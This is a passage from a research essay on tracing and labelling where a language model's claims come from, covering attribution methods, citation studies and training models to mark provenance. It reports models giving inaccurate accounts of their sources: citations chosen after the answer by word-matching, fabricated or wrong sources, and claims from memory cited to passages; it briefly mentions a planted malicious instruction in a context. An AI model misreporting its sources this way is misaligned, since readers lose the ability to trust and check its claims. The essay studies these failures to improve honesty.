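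If the model later finds a book that describes the epidemic, the label on claim 4 changes to "recorded", even though the model first wrote the claim from its parameters. The label describes the support available for the claim, whether or not the model relied on it.

"I found none" describes the result of a search, and the claim's record should list what the model searched. "No record exists" is an inference from that result and from the assumption that the search would have found a record if there were one. The Bhāṭṭa school of Indian philosophy similarly held that a person can know there is no pot on the floor by failing to see one, but only if the pot would have been visible.

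NumTrace has examples with and without that premise. US rules let a company omit a column from its table of executives' deferred pay when it has nothing to report there, so a missing column supports the label "not reported". The researchers labelled 26 other figures "not found by rule" because their program found no value in the tagged data, and a company can disclose a figure without tagging it. Ozturk and Aydiner's format likewise requires a reason for every missing measurement and forbids a zero or default value in its place.

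A model can also answer correctly without evidence when the source is silent. Companies do not usually announce that nobody is buying them, so "no" is a good guess when someone asks whether a sale is pending. *Reading Is Not Leaking* identifies 359 such answers, where a guess of "no" was correct. On those questions, Mistral Medium 3.5 attached accurate word-for-word quotations to 32 right answers and 40 wrong ones, but even the right answers were guesses.

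### The objection that every fact involves interpretation

A historian might object that no claim is simply recorded. The clerk decided that Garrick counted as a labourer, and someone had to read the clerk's handwriting. Even company accounts require such decisions. NumTrace used 216 rules to extract its reference answers. An outside authority supplied 22 of them, and the researchers chose the other 194 themselves. Other reasonable choices would have changed some of the answers.

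The objection is right that "recorded" can't mean free of interpretation, but claims still differ in how much a reader has to accept. To believe the date of entry, the reader must accept that the register is genuine, that the clerk was careful and that the model read the entry correctly. To believe the release, the reader must also accept every assumption listed for claim 6. Even complete trust in the two documents isn't enough reason to believe the homecoming. A boundary with unclear cases is still useful if most claims fall clearly on one side or the other.

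Written conventions can settle many unclear cases. A programmer given NumTrace's written rules, but not its code or answers, produced the same result for 443 of 444 sampled items. This is good evidence that people can apply a convention consistently, but not that the convention is correct. When experts disagree about what a source states, the labeller can list the chosen reading as a premise and mark the claim as inferred.

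### How consistently people apply labels

Researchers usually measure agreement between labellers with a statistic that allows for chance, such as kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

If two people agree on 80 per cent of claims and would agree on 50 per cent by chance, κ is 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement.

For TROVE, eight graduate students labelled 5,199 sentences, and a tenth of the examples went to more than one student. Their kappa for the type of link ranged from 0.49 to 0.62, depending on the language and the number of documents. They agreed more on which source sentences were relevant, with a kappa of 0.60 to 0.74. The students were correcting labels that GPT-4o had proposed, and starting from the same labels may have raised their agreement.

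Metropolitansky and Larson used a simpler task with two labels, in which three annotators judged whether each sentence contained a factual claim. Their agreement, measured with a similar statistic, Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.44 in the first practice round. After two practice rounds and discussion of disagreements, it reached 0.72 overall and 0.86 where the annotators were confident. Because the two studies used different texts and tasks, we can't tell from them how much each extra label lowers agreement. But the improvement after the first practice round was larger than the difference between the two studies' final scores, which suggests that training matters a great deal.

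Five labels may be a sensible maximum for a first attempt, especially if labellers choose between them by answering yes-or-no questions. They can first ask whether a source states the claim, then whether named premises make it more likely. Two labellers who disagree about whether a claim is "recalled" or "gap-filled" would still agree that it has no source at hand.

Labellers may disagree even more about which claims a text contains than about how to label them. *Reading Is Not Leaking* compares two strong annotators, apparently language models, that extracted facts from company documents. Each found only 57 to 78 per cent of the other's facts. When both extracted the same fact, they agreed on its status (asserted, denied, planned and so on) 94.7 per cent of the time. Label agreement can therefore look high if it is calculated only on claims that both labellers found.

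Labellers can also agree on a label that measures the wrong thing. *Notes2Skills* (2026), which turns laboratory notes into instructions for AI agents, has an "epistemic status" field that marks unhedged statements as "fact" and statements with words such as "seems" or "may" as "judgment". Labellers could probably apply this rule consistently, but it captures the writer's confidence rather than the evidence for the statement. Garrick's homecoming would count as a fact because the model stated it without hedging.

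### When a model's labelling changes

Developers often use a language model to label training data, and a small change to its instructions can affect how often it uses labels that the change did not mention. *Reading Is Not Leaking* describes a model that labelled passages from company documents, using "observed" as one of several labels for how a text presents a fact. The developer then expanded the instructions to cover new kinds of fact and had the same model relabel the passages. The share of "observed" labels rose from 28.5 to 51.9 per cent. A separate annotator, used for evaluation, chose that label 7.7 per cent of the time.

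The change also affected the next model, which was trained on the new labels and agreed with the evaluation annotator at a rate of 0.43, down from 0.80. Lengthening the instructions might have changed how the labelling model read the original ones, but the cause is uncertain. The developer restored the earlier agreement by labelling the passages twice, using the old guide for the old kinds of fact and the new guide for the new kinds, and combining the results.

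The paper recommends treating each labelling run as a separate annotator with its own tendencies. For example, someone adding "not found" to an existing set of labels could run the model before and after the change on a few hundred claims that people had already labelled. They should compare the results claim by claim, because the model could apply "recorded" to different claims without changing that label's overall share.

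## Finding out where a model's claim came from

The label "recorded" describes the support available for a claim, but something else may have led the model to make it. Anyone tracing a claim has to ask whether a source supports it, whether that source caused the model to make it, and whether the model can tell.

Removing a document from the context and asking the model for its source can give different answers about where a claim came from. Suppose a model has the admissions register, the January roll and a guidebook to London prisons in its context. A researcher calculates how probable three sentences from its answer were, then removes a document and recalculates the probabilities. The researcher also asks the model for its source. The numbers in this example are invented.

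| Claim | Document removed | Does it state the claim? | Probability before | Probability after | Source the model names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Millbank Prison stood beside the Thames. | Guidebook | Yes | 0.92 | 0.90 | Guidebook |
| Garrick entered the gaol on 3 March 1847. | Register | Yes | 0.95 | 0.01 | Register |
| Garrick went home to his family. | Roll | No | 0.40 | 0.05 | Register |

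The guidebook supports the claim about Millbank but did little to produce it, since the model was about as likely to write the sentence without it. The register supports the date and also led the model to write it. The roll mentions no family and doesn't support the sentence about Garrick going home, but his absence from the roll made the model more likely to write that sentence. The model named the right document only for the date.

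*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) calls sources that support a claim *corroborative* and sources that cause a model to make it *contributive*. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation faithful only if the cited document both supports the claim and caused it. The cause matters most when something has gone wrong. If a model misread a passage, a search for the cause can find that passage and explain the mistake, whereas a search for support will find nothing. If the claim came from the model's parameters, it may be years out of date.

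### Checking a claim against the context

Tao and colleagues used a framework called CoPE to measure how much of an answer follows from its context. CoPE tests whether the context supports each statement in the answer. A small entailment model compares the statement with the context, in both directions to catch paraphrases, and scores it between 0 and 1. Statements that score above 0.7 count as "contextual" and the rest as "parametric". On test sets that mixed 15 contextual statements with 5 others, CoPE misclassified fewer than 0.5 per cent of the statements.

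The models drew more on the first quarter of the context than on the last quarter, even when the context was only 50 sentences long. Unsupported statements became more common towards the end of an answer, so a reader with little time might check the last few sentences first.

The labels "contextual" and "parametric" do not necessarily identify what caused a claim. CoPE would label the sentence about Millbank contextual, although the model hardly needed the guidebook to produce it. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that their parametric category also includes new inferences, such as Garrick's release.

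In one of their experiments, they swapped the names of people and places so that the context became false. The share of the models' statements that the context entailed fell from 76 to 65 per cent for Gemini 1.5 Pro and from 72 to 69 per cent for GPT-4o. Some of the original matches may therefore have come from the models' parameters rather than the context, though the models may also have avoided copying statements that were now false.

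### Removing parts of the context

ContextCite looks for causes by removing text and measuring the effect on a claim:

1. Split the context into passages, usually sentences.
2. Make a number of random versions of the context, keeping or dropping each passage with equal chance.
3. For each version, calculate the probability *f* that the model would write the original claim.
4. Convert each probability to ln(*f* ÷ (1 − *f*)), which has no upper or lower limit and is easier to fit.
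5. Fit the equation ln(*f* ÷ (1 − *f*)) ≈ *b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + …, where *vᵢ* is 1 if the version kept passage *i* and 0 if it did not.

Each passage's score is its weight *wᵢ*. A claim usually depends on only a few passages, so the fitting method gives passages with little effect a weight of zero.

If the documents' effects are additive, the guidebook's weight for the claim about Millbank is ln(0.92 ÷ 0.08) − ln(0.90 ÷ 0.10), or about 0.2. The register's weight for the date of entry is about 7.5, and the roll's weight for the homecoming is about 2.5.

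Removing passages at random handles repeated information better than removing them one at a time. Suppose the context also includes a printed transcript of the register, and either document is enough to give the date a probability of 0.95. Removing either one alone changes nothing, so both seem irrelevant. When ContextCite drops passages at random, both documents are missing from about a quarter of the versions of the context, and the probability in those falls to 0.01. Each document then gets a weight of about 3.8, half of what the register would get if it were the only copy.

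Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. Using only 32 random versions of the context, it matched or beat the alternatives, including one that used the model's attention weights. When the researchers hid a malicious instruction in the context, ContextCite ranked it as the most influential passage more than 95 per cent of the time.

They also tested whether the passages that most influenced an answer supported it. They gave Llama-3-8B only the passages that had most influenced its answer and asked whether the answer was correct. The model distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones better this way than when it had the whole context. For Garrick's homecoming, this check would pick out the roll, and a reader would quickly see that it mentions no family.

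Removing each of *n* tokens in turn takes *n* extra runs of the model, which is a lot of computation for a long document. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, estimate all *n* effects together by turning tokens down gradually instead of deleting them, and using the slopes to calculate what deletion would do. The number of runs grows in proportion to √(log(1/ε)) ÷ ε, where ε is the error the user will accept, and does not depend on the length of the context. They prove that no method of this type can do substantially better. The guarantee requires the model to respond smoothly as tokens are turned down, and they tried the method only on a model with a billion parameters. The method also estimates the effect of removing one token at a time, so it would still miss a date that appears twice.

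### Changing what a passage contains

A small drop in probability shows that the model did not need the passage, but the model may have used it anyway. A researcher could check by editing the guidebook to put Millbank Prison beside the Severn and asking again. The model is following the guidebook if its answer changes to "the Severn", and relying on its parameters if it still answers "the Thames".

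Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested whether dates and other numbers in a model's answers came from its memory or from the retrieved passages. They found a number that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked the question again. If the new answer gave the original number, they classed the claim as coming from memory. They discarded the 19 to 24 per cent of cases where the result was unclear.

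Across five sizes of Qwen2.5, the share of claims that came from memory rose from 1.2 per cent at half a billion parameters to 13.3 per cent at 14 billion. For Llama-3.1-8B it was 15.7 per cent. In the four models with more than 1.5 billion parameters, 89 to 100 per cent of claims from memory had a citation, about the same share as for claims from the passages.

These rates depend on how far the replacement is from the truth. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rate was 4.6 per cent when the replacement date was off by 2 to 5 years, 8.2 per cent when it was off by 18 to 40 years, and 16.3 per cent when it was off by 120 to 200 years. A model is more likely to answer from its parameters when the passage looks absurd, so the test partly measures resistance to bad sources. In about a quarter of cases, the 14-billion-parameter model gave both numbers and added that the source appeared to be wrong, which a historian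 would find more useful than either number alone.

The editing is also easy to get wrong. Abbas and colleagues first changed the text of each passage but not its title, so the title "2016 Summer Olympics" could still appear above an account that gave the year as 2029. Correcting this roughly halved the rates.

They then tested whether other methods could identify which claims came from memory without editing the passages and rerunning the model. The scores below are areas under the ROC curve for distinguishing the two kinds of claim, averaged over six models. Guessing would score 0.5.

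| What the method measures | Average score |
|---|---|
| How much the context changes the model's prediction of the number itself | 0.79 |
| How much the context changes the probability of the whole sentence | 0.67 |
| The largest effect of removing one passage | 0.61 |
| Whether any passage entails the claim | 0.51 |

ContextCite, which they ran on one model, scored 0.507.

Abbas and colleagues argue that the entailment check failed because a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer. This is a good argument about ordinary use, where the guidebook does put Millbank beside the Thames, but it does not fit their experiment, in which the edited passages no longer contained the number in the claim. An accurate checker should have rejected those claims, so the low score is better evidence that small entailment models fail to detect a changed date.

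Even the best method mainly detects which claims the model can produce without the source. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original number without any passages for 220 of the claims, but it still followed the edited passage for 191 of those. Millbank's location staying at 0.90 without the guidebook is therefore only weak evidence that the model didn't use the guidebook.

Whether to act on such a detector depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If missing a claim from memory is *c* times as bad as flagging a sound one, flagging helps only when its precision is above 1 ÷ (1 + *c*). If the two mistakes are equally bad, precision must exceed 0.5, and Abbas and colleagues achieved 0.45 at best. If a missed claim is three times as bad, the threshold falls to 0.25. With that weighting, flagging cut the weighted total of mistakes by 32 per cent for the largest model, but it made no difference for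 three of the six models.

### Citations added after the answer

*Citation Failure* (2025) distinguishes among systems that choose the evidence first, systems that write citations along with the answer, and systems that find citations for a finished answer. In the last group, the cited document cannot have caused the answer unless the model had already seen it. But even when a model writes the citation and the answer together, the answer may be settled before the model searches for a passage that resembles it. Wallat and colleagues call this *post-rationalisation*.

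Researchers ran an experiment on Command R+, a model that Cohere trained to cite documents. They took a phrase of a few words from one of its answers, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to a different document and asked the question again. When the altered document was a random one, 12 per cent of the new answers that repeated the phrase cited that document for it. The figure was 57 per cent when the document was relevant but the model had not cited it before.

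Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B and added a control without the planted words. In one example, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. When they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary instead.

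Citations moved in this way for 14.0, 9.1 and 14.8 per cent of claims on three Wikipedia-based question sets, and for 2.9 per cent on a set based on web pages. Three models that developers had trained further with rewards for correct answers did no better. When the altered passage was one that the answer already cited for another sentence, the control showed that the planted words did not explain the high citation rate. The new answers cited that passage 79 to 90 per cent of the time with the planted words and 100 per cent of the time without them.

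The two rates are hard to compare, partly because Khan and Bhuyan counted all claims, while Wallat and colleagues counted only answers that repeated the phrase. Both experiments show that a few matching words can change which passage a model cites without changing its answer. The answer may still have come from the original passage.

In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, Van Dort and Heuss (2026) looked for the internal mechanism that leads Llama-3.1-8B to cite a document. They ran the model on each question twice, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one, then copied internal activations from one run into the other to see which ones changed whether the model started a citation or ended the sentence.

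When the question was about the capital of Uganda, the model's citation depended heavily on whether "Uganda" appeared in both the question and the document. The activations at the answer, "Kampala", were not among those that affected the citation most. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that the model can choose a citation by a shallow process that runs alongside the one producing the answer. Strengthening the components they identified by 20 per cent restored more than 90 per cent of missing citations and barely affected the answers, which is good evidence that these components influence citation.

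Their main experiments used one small model and very short documents, so other models may cite differently. But a model that cites by matching names could cite the register for any sentence about Garrick, including the one about his homecoming.

### Tracing a claim to the training data

If a claim did not come from the context, the model produced it from its parameters, either by recalling something or by guessing. Repeated questioning can help distinguish the two. *KScope* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) asked each question in 20 wordings and collected 100 answers, then used statistical tests to determine whether the model favoured one answer, divided its answers among several or answered more or less at random.

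The distribution of a model's answers is more informative than a single measure of uncertainty. A model that splits its answers 45, 45 and 10 per cent between three options has almost the same entropy, a standard measure of spread, as one that splits them 60, 20 and 20. But the first model gives two answers equally often, while the second gives one answer three times as often as either alternative. Even consistent answers don't prove that a model is recalling something. Asked what Garrick did after leaving the gaol, a model might answer "he went home" nearly every time because stories about prisoners often end that way.

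When the training data is public, a program can search it for the model's words. OLMoTrace, which Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built at the Allen Institute for AI, searches trillions of tokens. It uses a *suffix array*, a list of every position in the training text, sorted by the words that follow. The program looks up a phrase in this list much as a person looks up a word in a dictionary. Doubling the text adds one step to a search, so searching a trillion tokens takes about 40 steps.

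*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the procedure. For each word of the answer, the program finds the longest run of words that starts there and also appears in the training text. It trims the runs so that they do not split words and discards any that lie inside a longer one. It can then retrieve and rank the documents that contain the remaining runs.

The examples there come from an answer about Celine Dion. One matching phrase is "Charlemagne, Quebec, Canada, Dion began", which almost certainly comes from a text about her. Another is "performing at a young age and gained", which could come from the biography of nearly any singer. A reader who sees the second phrase highlighted learns nothing about whether the claim is true of Dion.

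OLMoTrace also needs the wording to match exactly. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code with renamed variables. It did well on snippets of 7 tokens, but on snippets longer than 15 it fell 30 to 45 points behind a rival method on a 100-point scale. Each new name broke a long match into short pieces that many documents shared. A model that had learned about Millbank from a gazetteer would probably paraphrase the entry, which would break the match in the same way.

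*Influence estimates* predict how a model's output would have differed if a particular document had been missing from its training. Retraining a large model without each document in turn is impossible in practice, so researchers approximate the effect mathematically.

*TRAK* (2023) tested such estimates on mT5, a multilingual language model. The researchers trained it further on a set of abstracts, picked out facts that it got right only afterwards, and checked whether the estimates pointed to the abstracts that state those facts. A simple search for matching words found these abstracts more reliably. But when the researchers retrained the model without the abstracts that TRAK had ranked highest, its accuracy on the facts fell further than when they retrained it without the abstracts that state them. A text can therefore help to produce a claim without stating it, as with Garrick's roll.

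Developers can also train a model to identify the sources of its claims. In 2024 Khalifa and colleagues proposed *source-aware training*, which attaches an identifier to each training document so that the model learns to associate the identifier with the document's facts. A second stage of training teaches the model to give the identifier along with its answer. For example, a model trained on a gazetteer labelled "G-204" could answer that Millbank Prison stood beside the Thames and add "G-204".

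In their experiments on artificial biographies, this worked without making the model much worse at predicting text, but only if the training data presented each document in several forms. Huang and colleagues extended the idea in 2025 to real collections such as Wikipedia. Their models cited more accurately when training restated each fact in varied ways and gave practice in producing the identifier from the fact as well as the fact from the identifier.

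An identifier would give readers a document to look up when a model recalls a claim, which no other method here does without searching the training data. But the model can give the wrong identifier. Also, thousands of documents may mention a well-known fact, and the one the model cites may have contributed very little to its claim. The method doesn't help with models already trained without identifiers.

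### Reading the model's activations

A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict a property of a text from a model's activations. If **h** is the list of activations at the last token of a claim, a simple probe calculates a score **w***ₖ* · **h** + *bₖ* for each label *k* and picks the label with the highest score. In principle, a probe could detect that a claim was gap-filled even if the model stated it as fact.

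Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, tried something similar with medical claims. The study used 22 open models and 20,611 claims, each with one of four grades for the strength of its evidence rather than the kind.

The probes identified the right grade 47 per cent of the time in the median model. When Tayebi Arasteh asked the models to state the grade, they were right 22 per cent of the time, slightly below the 25 per cent expected from guessing at random among four grades. Tayebi Arasteh concludes that the models contain information about the strength of evidence but do not express it.

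That gap is less impressive than it looks. Of the test claims, 48.5 per cent were graded "low", so a program that always answered "low" would have been right more often than the typical probe. The probes had also learned from thousands of graded examples how common each grade was, while the models saw at most eight examples, two for each grade.

A fairer comparison is the correlation between scores and grades, which was 0.34 for the probes and about zero for the models' own grades when they saw no examples. The probes therefore did detect something.

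Much of what the probes detected was the wording of the claims. They did not carry over to new medical topics or to a different grading system, and the smallest model gave the best results. The grades were also a problem, because about 96 per cent came from a database of clinical trials, where the grade depended on how a trial's risk of bias compared with that of the other trials. One sentence about a trial's findings gives a model little basis for predicting that grade.

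A probe for evidential status could make the same mistake and learn, for example, that gap-filled claims tend to be about feelings and families. Researchers could guard against this by pairing the same sentence with different evidence. They could place "He went home to his family" after a letter from Garrick's wife describing his return, and again after the register alone. A probe that separated the two cases could not be relying on the claim's wording.

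### Asking the model

The simplest method is to ask the model which lines its answer came from. Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026), in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, checked such replies by giving the model only the lines it had named and asking the original question again. They call the named lines *verifiable* if the model gives the same answer. The lines were verifiable in 74 per cent of cases for GPT-4o, 65 per cent for GPT-4o mini and 53 per cent for Gemini 2 Flash, all of which are now old models.

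Lin and colleagues built a program, BLIP, that finds a small set of lines from which the model gives the same answer as it does from the full text. It first narrows the text down, then removes sentences until removing any other would change the answer. They developed it partly for journalists searching police files for the names of officers who had used force. Checking an answer against a few lines is much quicker than rereading a 35-page file.

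BLIP's results always pass the test because it keeps only lines that do, but those lines may not support the answer. A model that misreads a line will probably misread it again. If the model can answer from its parameters, it needs no lines at all. For the question about Millbank, BLIP might remove every sentence of the guidebook and still get "beside the Thames".

Researchers can test a model's knowledge of its own output more directly, because they know who produced each word. In their experiments with word pairs, Ranjan and colleagues first asked models immediately, in the same short exchange, whether they had produced each word or been given it. All six models identified every word they had produced. They didn't need to remember how the word had arisen, since it was still in the conversation. Their accuracy on words they had been given varied more, and fell to 48 per cent for one model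 in one version of the test.

After a delay and without feedback, the models correctly attributed 76 per cent of supplied words to the user, but they also attributed 62 per cent of their own words to the user. They tended to answer "supplied" regardless of the source, and their overall accuracy was only 57 per cent, where guessing would give 50. Telling the models after each answer whether they were right made their accuracy on the two kinds of word almost equal but left overall accuracy at 57 per cent.

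Llama 3.3 70B was a clear exception and distinguished the two kinds of word well. The six models came from the Gemma 3 and Llama families and were far from the strongest available in 2026, so newer ones may do better. Ranjan and colleagues also left the maximum context length at the software's default. If the conversation exceeded that limit, the software may have cut off the early turns, and the models would then have been answering questions about words no longer in their context.

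During a conversation, the software can log what the user typed, what a search returned and what the model wrote. A program can then check this log instead of relying on the model's account of its sources. The log can show that the register was in the context when the model wrote about Garrick's homecoming, but not whether the register influenced that passage.

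## Training a model to write the marks

A log can show what was in the context when a model wrote about Thomas Garrick, but readers need to see the status of each claim in the answer itself. A developer can ask for marks in the prompt, fine-tune the model on labelled answers, or reward correct marks during reinforcement learning. A second system can add marks to a finished answer.

### Prompting and marking afterwards

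Prompting takes the least work, and most recent models follow the requested format well, but they are less reliable about what they put in the marks. Wei and colleagues, whose GenProve method trains a model to write marks, prompted 14 other models to answer questions from documents and end each factual sentence with a tag. The tag lists source sentences and labels how each relates to the claim: quotation, compression or inference, which are three of TROVE's four labels. GPT-5 used the format correctly in 99.85 per cent of its answers, but its F1 for matching the reference tags was only 17.9 out of 100. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 42.9.

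Both models are now old, and F1 may exaggerate the difference between them. Human raters gave their tags nearly the same score, 3.17 out of 5 for GPT-5 and 3.23 for Gemini. A model's F1 falls whenever its labelling convention differs from the one used in the reference labels, for example on how closely a sentence must follow its source to count as a quotation.

Adding marks after the text is written is less common. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), a survey, found that 58 per cent of the methods it reviewed for citing outside sources retrieve evidence before writing, and 18 per cent look for it afterwards. According to *C²-Cite* (2026), writing citations along with the answer takes one pass but depends on the model following the format. Tracing sources afterwards works with untuned models but takes a second stage of computation.

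Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compared the two approaches, mostly using Llama-3.1-8B. Human judges found every claim properly supported in 78 per cent of answers with citations added afterwards and 69 per cent of answers with citations written along the way. Fabricated or wrong sources appeared in 37 and 41 per cent of answers, respectively.

The automatic scores are harder to interpret. On one dataset, citations written with the answer scored 94 per cent for correctness, which combines precision and recall. A score that high requires recall of at least 89 per cent, yet the citations' coverage, which the paper defines almost identically to recall, was 27 per cent.

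One advantage of using a second system for status marks is that it can search every document for support for each finished claim. It also has to detect when even the best match doesn't support the claim, as with Garrick's homecoming.

### Early models that cited sources

Developers have trained models to cite since at least 2021, when Nakano and colleagues at OpenAI built WebGPT. This version of GPT-3 learned to search the web and collect quotations, first by imitating people and then from human preferences between answers. DeepMind's GopherCite, which Menick and colleagues described in 2022, backed its answers with word-for-word quotations and could decline to answer. Self-RAG, by Asai and colleagues (2023), comes closer to marking evidential status. A critic model trained on GPT-4's judgements added labels to the training text, including whether a passage supported a statement fully, partly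 or not at all. The final model learned to write these labels itself.

### GenProve's training data

Wei and colleagues started with a public collection of questions, documents and long answers. They numbered the sentences in the documents and had GPT-4o tag each answer sentence separately. Three annotators removed or corrected unusable answers and malformed tags. Three experts then checked whether the cited sentences fully supported each answer sentence and whether the relation was right. They revised or discarded answers that failed.

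In this format, part of an answer about Garrick might look like this:

| Sentence | Tag |
|---|---|
| Garrick entered the gaol on 3 March 1847. | Register, sentence 12, quotation |
| He was born in 1817 or 1818. | Register, sentence 12, inference; register, sentence 13, inference |

Sentence 12 of the register gives the date and sentence 13 gives his age.

The paper lists 12,540 "instances" for fine-tuning, 5,256 for reinforcement learning and 4,838 for testing. These are probably individual links to source sentences, since the paper's other totals imply only about 2,900 answers. Its percentages for correct format are all consistent with a test set of 658 answers.

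### The two training stages

GenProve starts from Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Supervised fine-tuning on the tagged reference answers teaches the model the format and much about which sentences to cite.

The second stage uses a form of reinforcement learning called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It compares several answers to the same question and makes those that beat the group's average more probable. Each answer's score is

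*R* = α*R*ₛᵢₘ + β*R*ₚᵣₒᵥ,

where α and β set the weight of each part.

*R*ₛᵢₘ measures how similar the model's answer is to the reference answer. For each sentence the model wrote, the program finds the reference sentence closest in meaning. If the two are close enough, the sentence's score depends on how much wording they share in the same order. Otherwise, the score is zero. *R*ₛᵢₘ is the average of these scores.

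*R*ₚᵣₒᵥ measures the tags and works in the opposite direction. For each reference sentence, the program finds the closest sentence in the model's answer and calculates F1 between their sets of links. A link counts as correct only if the document, sentence and relation all match. A reference sentence scores zero if the model wrote nothing close enough to it. *R*ₚᵣₒᵥ is the average score over the reference sentences.

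Suppose the model cites both register sentences for Garrick's birth year but labels the one about his age as a quotation. One of its two links is correct, so precision is 0.5. It has reproduced one of the two reference links, so recall is also 0.5, and

F1 = 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5.

The score would be the same if the model had cited the wrong sentence for his age, although that mistake would give a reader more trouble.

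If the tag on the date of entry is perfect, *R*ₚᵣₒᵥ for the two-sentence answer is 0.75. If each sentence also scores 0.8 for similarity, and α and β are both 0.5, the reward is 0.775.

Now suppose the model adds "He went home to his family", which resembles nothing in the reference. *R*ₚᵣₒᵥ stays at 0.75 because the reference sentences have not changed. *R*ₛᵢₘ falls to 1.6 ÷ 3, or 0.53, and the total falls to about 0.64. The invented sentence therefore lowers the reward, but by the same amount whether the model tags it as a quotation from the register or as having no source.

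### What the training achieved

The table gives F1 for the tags and two overall ratings out of 5, one by a language model and one by people. Each rating averages one score for the text and four for the tags.

| | F1 | Model's rating | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProve | 51.2 | 3.14 | 3.36 |
| GLM-4.5 | 44.6 | 2.63 | 2.39 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.9 | 2.57 | 2.60 |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 32.5 | 2.25 | 2.42 |
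| GPT-5 | 17.9 | 2.23 | 2.72 |

After training, the small model GenProve outperformed much larger ones on this task, though it also had the advantage of learning the reference convention from examples. Its F1 was 92.4 when Wei and colleagues counted only whether it cited the right documents, so most of its errors concern the exact sentence or the relation.

They also removed parts of the training. BLEU in the next table measures how closely the wording matches the reference answer.

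| | F1 | BLEU | Model's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full training | 51.2 | 42.2 | 3.14 |
| Fine-tuning only | 50.5 | 41.8 | 2.62 |
| No similarity reward | 60.3 | 24.6 | 2.71 |
| No tag reward | 24.7 | 11.9 | 2.20 |

Fine-tuning produced nearly all of the improvement in F1. Reinforcement learning added 0.7 points, which could easily be chance in a test of this size, but it raised the model's rating by half a point. One possible reason is that an answer gets zero for any relation that the reference uses and it doesn't. The reinforcement learning questions contained more inferences and compressions than the test questions, so this stage may have taught the model to use those labels more often.

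Inference remained the hardest relation. The rating model gave GenProve 4.43 for quotations, 2.45 for compressions and 1.40 for inferences, and no other model scored above 0.79 for inferences.

The data would not teach a model to mark Garrick's homecoming correctly. Every factual sentence in the reference answers has a source, because the experts removed or repaired those that lacked one, so the data contain no gap-filled claims with honest marks. As in TROVE, the "inference" label is also loose enough to cover the homecoming, because the guidelines allow commonsense conclusions that extend the evidence. The format can cite only sentences that exist, so it cannot cite the evidence for Garrick's release, which depends on a name missing from the roll.

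### A stricter reward

*TRACER* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), by several of the same researchers, applies the three labels to AI agents that use tools such as web search, calculators and programs that read text in images. An answer gets no reward unless it is correct and every tag passes a check. A tag passes if the tool call happened, the cited evidence is genuine and the evidence supports the sentence in the way the label indicates. Answers that meet both conditions get more reward for citing a larger share of the agent's tool calls.

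Reinforcement learning helped much more here. F1 for the tags rose from 70.7 after fine-tuning to 90.5 after reinforcement learning, and the share of correct answers rose from 73.6 to 78.2 per cent. The agent also made fewer tool calls. F1 still reached 82.8 without the all-or-nothing check and 79.3 without the bonus for citing tool calls, so the gain did not come from strictness alone. It isn't clear why the result differs so much from GenProve's, because the two projects used different data and the answers here averaged only 2.4 sentences.

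Yu and colleagues also took more care to select evidence that mattered. When building their data, they removed each cited piece of evidence and regenerated the answer and tags. If neither changed, they discarded the example. A language model did some of the later filtering and tag checking, so the trained agent may partly have learned what that model accepts.

The strict reward would penalize an honest mark on a gap-filled claim even more than GenProve's does. It requires every sentence to cite at least one tool call, so an answer containing "no source supports this" would receive zero reward. A developer would have to add "gap-filled" and "recalled" as valid labels and reward the model for using them correctly.

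### Lessons from training honest confidence

Researchers have made more progress in training models to express confidence honestly. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) describe one method, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*:

1. Sample ten answers to a question from the model.
2. For each answer, calculate the share of the other nine that do not contradict it.
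3. Convert that share into a phrase, such as "likely" for 0.55 to 0.70 or "very likely" for 0.80 to 0.90.
4. Have another model work the phrase into the answer.
5. Fine-tune the original model on the results.

They scored how well the phrases matched the model's consistency, where 1 is a perfect match and 0.5 means no relation. OLMo2 13B scored 0.52 before training, 0.58 when the prompt asked it to express uncertainty, and 0.78 after training. The trained model did almost as well on two other sets of questions. Its answers became less accurate, by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points.

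The position of the phrase mattered too. When the researchers put it in a separate sentence at the end, such as "It is likely", OLMo2 scored 0.73, and another model, Tülu 3, did no better than with prompting alone. Marks written as ordinary words may therefore be easier to learn than tags, although models see far more hedging than status marks in pretraining.

However, consistency can't replace evidence. Suppose that in nine of the ten samples Garrick went home, and in the other he went to a lodging house. Each of the nine matches eight of the other nine samples, a rate of 0.89, so the model would learn to write "Garrick very likely went home". That would accurately reflect how consistently the model answers, but the reader might take it for a conclusion from the documents.

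The way Eikema and colleagues prepare their data does carry over to evidential status. They take the model's own answers and change only the marks, so the model doesn't have to learn new facts at the same time. But the marks would have to come from a labeller with access to the documents, rather than from comparing samples. As with probes, the training data should pair the same sentence with different evidence, so that the model can't choose a mark from the wording alone.

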